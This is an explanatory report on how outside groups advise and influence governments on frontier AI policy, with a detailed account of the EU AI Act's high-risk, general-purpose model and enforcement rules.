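# Advising governments on frontier AI policy: the EU AI Act, US executive orders and national AI plans

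## How outside groups advise governments on AI, and how their influence is detected

Frontier AI policy is the set of laws, orders and plans governments use to try to steer frontier models and the wider use of AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union has acted mainly through legislation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies and public bodies across the member states. The United States has relied more on executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies, and on a national action plan. Australia, Canada, Colombia and the United Kingdom have published their own plans.

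The officials who write these texts take advice from companies, trade associations, universities and civil-society organisations. Civil-society organisations are non-profit bodies independent of government and business, such as rights groups, think tanks, unions and consumer associations. Some of the advice comes through public consultations, and much of it comes in meetings. Researchers can usually find out that a group gave advice, but it is much harder to find out whether the advice changed anything. The difficulty depends on which stage of lawmaking the group was trying to influence.

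### How an EU law gets written

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has in principle the sole right to propose EU laws, so it writes the first draft. The Treaties oblige it to consult widely before it does. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) centres on this duty. The public can contribute through a web portal called Have Your Say. Under the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), officials post a short "call for evidence" describing the problem and possible solutions, and leave it open for four weeks. They may add a questionnaire, which stays open for twelve weeks. Anyone can reply and attach a position paper. The portal displays the submissions alongside a timeline of the initiative, according to a guide by the health group EPHA (2025). Officials do not have to answer individual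 respondents, but they must publish a summary of the questionnaire responses and, later, a report on how far they took people's views into account.

The European Commission loosened these rules in April 2026. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it said it would try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and allowed itself to cut the twelve-week consultation period by up to six weeks when it runs other consultations alongside. Urgent proposals get a call for evidence "in principle", but the responsible commissioner can waive it in the most extreme cases. In epicenter.works' open letter *A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it* (2026), civil-society groups objected that the changes favour companies over the public. A legal critique on Verfassungsblog (2026) warned that duties rooted in the Treaties could become optional.

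The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, examined three cases (on corporate due diligence, migrant smuggling and farm policy) in which the Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations, citing urgency. She found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. In one case, the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. Outside groups therefore cannot count on the Commission holding a consultation.

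Outside groups also seek influence through meetings. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) tightened the rules on these. Since January 2025, Commission managers have met only groups on the EU's lobbying register, and the meetings and their minutes have been made public, according to the Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024). The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for open lobbying, welcomed the change but complained within months that readers often learn "almost nothing" from the minutes. A researcher can therefore establish that a meeting took place and who attended, but may not learn what anyone asked for.

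Once the proposal is out, two bodies amend it. In the European Parliament, a committee names a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's changes, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate over them. Outside groups send these people draft amendments, brief their staff and speak at hearings. This is the most open stage of the process because committees generally meet in public and each amendment carries the names of the members who tabled it. Parliament also usually settles its position at this stage. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing by Parliament's research service, reports that members challenged 20 of the 187 negotiating mandates that committees adopted at first reading between 2019 and 2024, and that every challenge failed.

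In the Council, where national governments sit, officials from the member states go through the text in working groups, and the country holding the rotating presidency drafts the compromises. The Council doesn't invite public submissions, so a group that wants to be heard has to lobby ministries in the capitals, which favours organisations with national branches. The working groups meet behind closed doors, and the Council releases their papers mostly on request, sometimes only after a lawsuit. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023) announced one such ruling, in favour of Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official. He won again in October 2025. El Harch, in *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, recounts that De Capitani had asked for 33 working papers in March 2023, that the Council released 27 in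 full and three in part, and that the court annulled its refusal of the rest. The court also held that he could not use such a lawsuit to make the Council publish papers in its register. By the time he won, the migration laws involved in the dispute had been law for more than a year.

Parliament, Council and Commission then agree a common text in trilogues, closed negotiations that the Treaties do not mention. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team and the presidency negotiates for the Council. They work from a table with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the emerging compromise, which staff revise between political meetings. The Commission's formal role is to help the other two agree, though one expert cited by Del Monte sees it as a committed negotiator for its own draft. There were 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 term. The public can see Parliament's mandate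 and the names of its main negotiators, but usually not the fourth column while it is still changing. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that institutions may withhold these tables only for reasons specific to the document. The ruling is more useful for studying past negotiations than for influencing current ones, because the text may change before a requested copy arrives.

An idea that first appears in Parliament, the Council or trilogue has not been through the Commission's consultation, and probably no one has studied its effects. The Commission, a rival institution, says that Parliament no longer assesses the impact of its own amendments and that the Council never has.

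*Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a guide for campaigners, lists what the AI Act left to be written after adoption: guidelines, delegated and implementing acts (secondary laws that fill in detail), codes of practice, templates and technical standards. The Commission drafts much of this through its new AI Office. Standards bodies write the standards, and national authorities decide how to enforce the rules in their own countries. The Act also created two formal roles for outsiders. An advisory forum brings together industry, academia and civil society, and the Commission appoints its members for two years at a time. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

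The public can comment on many of these drafts through Have Your Say, but groups that wait for the draft may be late. In June 2024, months before the expected consultation on the guidelines, a coalition of digital-rights groups sent the Commission a file of existing AI systems that the coalition thought the Act's bans should cover.

### Rules, orders and plans in the United States

In Congress, members and their staff write the bills, and outside groups testify, brief staff and offer draft language. The executive branch acts in two quite different ways, and a comment's legal weight depends on which one it uses.

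To make a binding regulation, a federal agency normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In a process called "notice and comment", the agency publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes written comments, which anyone can read online. The agency must consider the comments and explain the final rule, but it doesn't have to agree with them. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. The published explanation often goes through the main comments one by one and gives reasons for accepting or rejecting them. This provides an official account of why a text changed, which is rare in this field. But agency lawyers write it with a judge in mind, so it isn't a full record of how the agency reached its decision.

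An executive order or an action plan carries no such duty. White House staff write the text, agencies comment on drafts in private, and the public normally sees it when the president signs it, so outside groups have to find other ways to give advice. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the 1946 Act, so nobody can sue the White House for ignoring their letter.

Outside groups can advise a government by answering a request for information, a public notice that asks for views without proposing a rule. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied a 2024 request from a Commerce Department agency about AI models whose inner parameters anyone can download. It drew 326 comments, 17 of them from non-profits. Such comments are usually public, so researchers can see who asked for what and when, but officials do not have to say what they did with them.

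Private meetings and memos leave much less public evidence. White House records generally stay closed to the public until at least five years after a president leaves office, and a think tank's memo becomes public earlier only if someone publishes or leaks it.

Outside groups also second experts to governments. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, typically for up to two years, and the home institution may keep paying some or all of their salary. These experts may end up drafting the policy text. Their influence is hard to attribute because they answer to the government but bring the ideas, and often the contacts, of the organisation that lent them.

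Executive orders and national AI plans mostly direct agencies to write guidance, run tests or report by a deadline. This work involves new requests, drafts and meetings, through which a group can influence how an order is carried out even if it failed to get its wording into the text. An agency may also drop a task that a group succeeded in getting into an order.

### What American charities may do

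US tax law pushes non-profits towards the executive branch. A 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts, may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its work. Because that phrase is vague, most charities can choose a spending test instead. It lets them spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend each year on their charitable mission, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission could spend $250,000 on lobbying, but only a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. Private foundations, which finance many of these charities, pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying, though they may give general support to charities that lobby.

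Under these rules, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which means bills and similar measures before Congress, state legislatures or local councils, and ballot questions put to voters. Regulations, executive orders and action plans are not legislation, so a charity can answer a request for information, comment on a proposed rule or send the White House a draft order without using any of its lobbying allowance. Non-partisan analysis of a bill is also exempt, as is technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. But contacting an executive branch official to influence legislation, for example by asking for help getting a bill through Congress, counts as lobbying. A separate disclosure law defines lobbying more widely and can require an organisation to register if its paid staff press senior officials about an executive order, but it too exempts comments filed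 in response to a public notice.

Lobbying totals therefore miss much of what charities do to influence policy. A think tank that spent a whole year working on one executive order might report almost no lobbying.

### Four ways to look for influence

Here, a group has influence if the text, or what officials did with it, would have been different without the group. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so every method of detecting influence involves guessing. The same standard has to apply to companies, which may deserve more credit even though they claim less of it in public.

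The simplest way to detect influence is to compare successive drafts, find where a provision appeared or changed, and check whether the group's request came before or after. Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence than a shared idea, especially if the wording is unusual. In the EU, Parliament's named amendments make this comparison fairly easy, but changes made in the Council or in trilogue may not become public until weeks after they are agreed. For a White House order, only one version may be available. Groups may also share a source. If five of them copied a paragraph from the same academic article, matching the text to any one of them proves little.

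Preference attainment measures how close the final text is to what a group asked for. Researchers code each request, place it on a scale with the outcome, and compare the distances across groups. They can use the method on hundreds of submissions without inside access, but it does not by itself show that a group caused the outcome.

Suppose a ministry is planning a rule on how fast developers of frontier models must report serious accidents, and asks the public for views. A small charity proposes three days, an association of start-ups proposes thirty, and the final rule sets three. If each group is scored by how close the rule is to its proposal, on a scale from three to thirty days, the charity scores 100 per cent and the start-ups score zero. The charity then claims a victory in its annual report.

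Later a memo comes to light, dated two months before the consultation opened, showing that the minister had already settled on a three-day reporting deadline to match the country's cybersecurity law. The charity got the deadline it wanted, but its advice didn't affect the decision. Or suppose there was no memo, but the country's largest cloud company had also asked for three days because its own reporting systems already used that deadline, and the minister's notes on the decision mention only the company. The deadline would then have been three days even without the charity.

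Rough arithmetic shows that the match was weak evidence even before the memo turned up. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the charity's submission decided the number. If it did, a match was certain. If it did not, a match was still 90 per cent likely, because the ministry was already leaning that way. Seeing the match should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to about 22 per cent. An internal email in which the drafter pasted in the charity's paragraph and wrote that it changed her mind might have a 30 per cent chance of existing if the charity was decisive, and a 1 per cent chance if it was not. Finding that email would raise the estimate from 22 per cent to about 89.

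The score can also understate the charity's influence. If the ministry had settled on fifteen days, the charity would have scored 56 per cent and perhaps called the result a disappointment, even though the ministry might have chosen thirty without the campaign.

Researchers use process tracing to look for evidence like that email or the memo. They reconstruct the decision step by step from drafts, documents and interviews, and consider what evidence they would expect at each step if the group had mattered, or if something else had. Some findings can only rule out a claim of influence. For example, the claim fails if the official who wrote the clause never received the submission, directly or through anyone else. Other findings, like the drafter's email, are hard to explain unless the group had influence. The work is slow, so it is feasible for only a handful of decisions, and it depends on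 which papers survive and who will talk.

The remaining evidence is what participants say, which can include things no document records, but they have reasons to shade their accounts. Charities need to show funders results, and officials like to describe a decision as their own or as the result of wide consultation. Iwańska and colleagues call the AI Act's list of banned practices "a major win for civil society advocacy". They may be right, but they wrote for a fund that finances such advocacy, and their organisation was pressing the Commission over how to carry out the Act. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, already contained a list of bans, so the claim needs evidence about what happened before that proposal or what changed after it. An account is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, such as when an official admits that a lobbyist supplied the wording or a campaigner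 concedes that the ministry had already decided.

### Grading the evidence

Three grades follow from this, and they apply to companies and civil-society organisations alike.

- Strong evidence: the record shows that decision-makers did not already plan to do what the group asked, that the request reached them, and that they changed course because of it. At least two independent sources support this, one of them from the government side, such as an internal draft or an official's specific account. Someone has looked for rival explanations, including a more powerful actor with the same request, and they do not fit.
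- Moderate evidence: the request came before the change, there was a known route to the drafters, and the match is distinctive (unusual wording, a particular number, a mechanism few others proposed). At least one serious rival explanation remains open, often because the government's side of the story is missing.
- Weak evidence: the outcome resembles the request, or a participant claims credit, and there is little else.

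Some findings are evidence against influence. The minister's memo, for example, is good evidence that the charity had no effect. Where two groups made the same request and either would have been enough, the fair description is a joint push, and neither group can claim sole credit.

The grades measure how much is known about a group's influence, not how much the group achieved. This matters most when comparing Brussels with Washington. A group that got one amendment through a parliamentary committee may be able to document every step, while a group that shaped a whole section of an executive order in a few private calls may have no evidence to present until the archives open.

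## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems and general-purpose models

To judge what outside groups got out of the AI Act, one first has to know what it requires. The Act reached its present form in five steps:

- April 2021: the Commission proposed it.
- December 2022 to December 2023: the Council and then Parliament adopted their positions, and trilogue negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023.
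- March to August 2024: Parliament approved the text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.
- February to November 2025: the bans took effect on 2 February and the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August. The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November.
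- July and August 2026: the amendments entered into force on 27 July, and the AI Office gained its powers over models on 2 August.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It mainly postponed the duties on high-risk systems, officially because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained component, such as the one behind a chatbot. A system is what someone builds around it, with an interface and a purpose. The duties on systems depend on what people use them for, and those on models depend on what they can do.

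The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy duties. The duties are lighter for providers of chatbots, who must let users know that they are dealing with AI, and of media generators, who must mark the output as synthetic. For most other systems, companies have only a general duty to support their staff in learning about AI, which the amendments softened.

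Most duties fall on providers and deployers. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its own work. The Act covers companies outside the EU if they sell there, or if people in the EU use their system's output. It doesn't cover purely military or national-security uses, or systems made only for scientific research.

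### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product rule, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The relevant law must also require an outside body to assess that product before it goes on sale. Medical devices, lifts and toys are typical examples.

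The amendments narrowed this rule. AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The law firm DLA Piper writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that software that optimises a factory's energy use may fall outside the rule, unlike software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts the equipment down. The rule also no longer covers products that need outside approval only because of something like radio interference.

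Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I that covers cars and aircraft, where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products still in the original part, it must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be relaxed because a product law already gives equal protection.

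The other rule, in Article 6(2), covers specific uses in eight areas that Annex III lists:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas or electricity
- education, such as admissions, grading and catching cheats in exams
- employment, such as screening applicants, promoting or dismissing workers and monitoring their performance
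- essential services, such as public benefits, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

Annex III names particular uses within each of these areas, so a system can be used in one of them without being high-risk. For example, Annex III lists credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission can add uses by delegated act if they are as risky as those already listed.

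The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that it planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

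### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the category. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available when the provider intends the system to do at least one of these things:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicate applications
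- (b) improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; one use would be flagging that a teacher's grades look unlike that teacher's usual marks
- (d) prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files

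The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work, their health or their behaviour. Scoring a person usually means profiling them, so many of the systems that rights groups worry about most cannot use the exemption.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. The law firm Cooley notes that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement in 2026 but that Parliament and the Council refused.

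On the shortened form, providers no longer have to summarize why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where it is on sale. Outsiders can look up which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but they can't check its reasoning. An authority can review that reasoning and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### What providers of high-risk systems must do

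The July 2026 regulation lists only the changes to the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, merges them into the full text. Articles 9 to 15 of the merged text contain the requirements for high-risk systems.

The provider has to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from normal use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then removes the dangers it can through design, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act doesn't define an acceptable level, so the provider makes the initial judgement.

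Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. That can require data on ethnicity, health or religion, which EU privacy law normally protects. The Act allows providers to use such data only when no alternative, such as synthetic data, would work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendments extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, still only where strictly necessary.

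Before launch, the provider must compile a technical file on the system's design, training, testing and limits, and keep it for ten years. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The system must record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what happened, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must also give deployers instructions covering how accurate the system is, when it may fail and how to interpret its output.

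The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The system must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and secure against attacks such as poisoned training data. Finally, the provider needs a quality-management system, meaning written procedures and named people responsible for meeting these requirements.

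Much of this wording is vague, and technical standards are supposed to specify what counts as "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate" accuracy. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps updated. The rest were still in development.

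High-risk systems must then undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the requirements. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety law, often with an outside assessor. For nearly all Annex III uses, the provider assesses the system itself, without outside review before it goes on sale. The exception is biometrics, where the provider needs a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards.

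The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on other regulated products, and, for Annex III uses, registers the system in the EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally. If the provider later makes a substantial modification that it did not plan for in the original assessment, it must repeat the assessment.

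After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. It has ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring system could be reportable even if nobody was physically hurt.

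### What deployers must do

Deployers have fewer duties than providers, most of them in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if it looks dangerous, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months.

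Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, and may not use one that its provider has not registered.

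Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer, such as a bank or insurer, that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants is normally exempt.

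The assessment describes:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms they face
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer updates the assessment when circumstances change and sends the results to the national authority. The amendments allow it to reuse relevant parts of any impact assessment it has already done under data-protection law. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Outside groups can still help shape the template, because comments are open until 15 January 2027 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

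The public will see little of these assessments. A public authority's database entry includes a summary of the assessment's findings, but a bank doesn't have to publish anything. Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the Act's €15 million fine, so for most deployers the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

### When the high-risk duties begin

Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026), and Annex I products from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027).

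Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The amendments apply this exemption to a whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit of a system in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. The effect depends on how often providers redesign their products. Software companies update theirs constantly, but the Act doesn't settle which updates are significant. The choice of date can therefore affect whether some systems ever become subject to the rules, as well as when.

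The rules are stricter for older systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. New systems for public authorities must comply from 2027 or 2028, like any others. Cooley's summary presents 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems in general, but the date appears in the Act's paragraph on older systems.

### General-purpose models

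Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and go into many different products. This definition is open to interpretation, so Commission guidelines from July 2025 added a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

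Every provider of such a model has four basic duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect publishers' machine-readable refusals to let others mine their work
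- publish a summary of the content it used for training, following an AI Office template

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from the need for a representative. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and publish its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

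A model falls into that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A common way to estimate that total is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The same model trained on half as much data would fall below it.

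The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger, and the Act lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, based on criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

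- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

The Act doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or the level of risk at which it must withhold a model. A code of practice fills in much of the detail. Providers can sign it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Signing the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard, and European Parliament Research reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for models.

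### Enforcement and fines

The rules for general-purpose models were in force for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents from a provider and test its model directly, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can order the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

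By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk, who writes a newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three think tanks and several allies urged EU leaders to follow up using the full range of powers. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations.

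National authorities supervise most AI systems, as opposed to models. The amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of systems: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems provided by police or banks. The AI Office can inspect premises and penalise a company that obstructs it by up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

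Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* sets out the ceilings for other fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking most provider or deployer duties | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 per cent |

The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The amendments extended the lower cap to somewhat bigger companies, known as small mid-caps, except in cases involving banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for breaking a high-risk duty, down from €15 million.

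Anyone, including a civil-society organisation, can complain to a national authority about a breach. Only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about it to the AI Office. A rights group that suspects a model provider of breaking the rules can write to the AI Office, persuade the scientific panel to raise an alert, or find one of the provider's customers willing to complain.

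### An example: a hiring tool

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in the EU in March 2026. A Danish software company with 80 employees uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and scores each candidate, and launches it in January 2028. A month later, a private supermarket chain in Belgium starts using the tool to shortlist applicants.

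The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers the screening of job applicants. The Danish company can't use the Article 6(3) exemption, since scoring candidates on their work history is profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard layout might have qualified.

| Who | What it owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| American model company | Documentation, information for the Danish company, copyright policy and training summary | From release in March 2026 |
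| American model company | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Notice within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ or expecting to; the rest from release |
| American model company and Danish tool maker | A written agreement on the information and technical access that the Danish company needs | From 2 December 2027 |
| Danish tool maker | Risk management, data checks, technical file, logging, instructions, oversight features, accuracy and security | Before launch in January 2028, then throughout the tool's life |
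| Danish tool maker | Self-assessment, declaration, CE mark and database entry | Before launch |
| Danish tool maker | Monitoring and incident reports | After launch |
| Belgian supermarket | Trained overseers, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants and, on request, explanations | From first use in February 2028 |

The supermarket does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. A city council would have to meet this stricter requirement, even if it used the same software on the same applicants.

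The Danish company needs the agreement because it can't see how the American developer trained its model. It has to examine its tool for bias and explain the tool's limits, and some of that work depends on what its supplier discloses. The amendments introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaching the duty to make such an agreement. They also confirmed that the duty applies to open-source suppliers of general-purpose models. The Danish company is small enough that the lower of the two caps applies, so with a turnover of €12 million it could be fined at most €360,000 for breaching its own duties.

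Small changes to the facts can change the duties considerably. Had the Danish company launched the same tool in November 2027, neither it nor the supermarket would owe any of the high-risk duties until the tool's design changed significantly. The Act doesn't settle whether switching to a newer model counts as such a change. If the American company sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead of a national authority. Under the 2025 guidelines, the Danish company would become a model provider too only if it retrained the model using more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

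If the supermarket asked a general chatbot to rank the applicants instead of using the Danish tool, it would be giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its maker did not intend. The supermarket would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties the table lists for the Danish company. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access. But if the maker had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it would not have to hand over the documentation, and the supermarket would have to prove compliance without it.

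## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and rights safeguards, 2020 to 2024

Outside groups began advising on these rules well before there was a draft. Between 20 February and 14 June 2020, the Commission asked the public to comment on a White Paper setting out options for regulating AI. It received 1,216 responses, more than in any later consultation on the Act.

### What groups wanted in 2020

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used the responses to compare what different kinds of groups wanted. It left out 460 anonymous responses, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. The remaining 505 came from companies and business associations (201), NGOs and consumer groups (109), universities and research institutes (85), and others such as trade unions and public authorities (110).

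The Commission had asked respondents to rate a series of items from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The researchers built two scores from the answers. One measures concern about AI and averages six questions about possible harms, such as danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights and discrimination. The other measures how strict a law the group wanted. It averages six questions about mandatory requirements: good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety. Regressions on the 400 or so groups that had answered enough of the questions gave these averages:

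| Type of group | Concern about AI | Strictness of rules wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses scored lowest on both measures, but even they rated the requirements as important on average. Technology companies seemed less worried about AI than other businesses, though that difference may be due to chance, and they wanted similarly strict rules. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

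The written comments differed in the same way. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, opposed self-regulation and wanted a trusted outsider to check whether companies complied.

These findings concern preferences. Tallberg and colleagues left the question of influence to later research and did not compare the scores with the Act, which was still under negotiation when they wrote. The scores could not have shown which groups influenced the Act. The Commission chose which requirements to ask about, and five of the six later became duties on providers of high-risk systems. Nearly every group had rated them as important, so nearly every group could claim that it got what it wanted. The scores also do not cover the duties of deployers or the exemption in Article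 6(3), which became two of the main disputes. Some groups may also have lobbied through other channels without answering the consultation.

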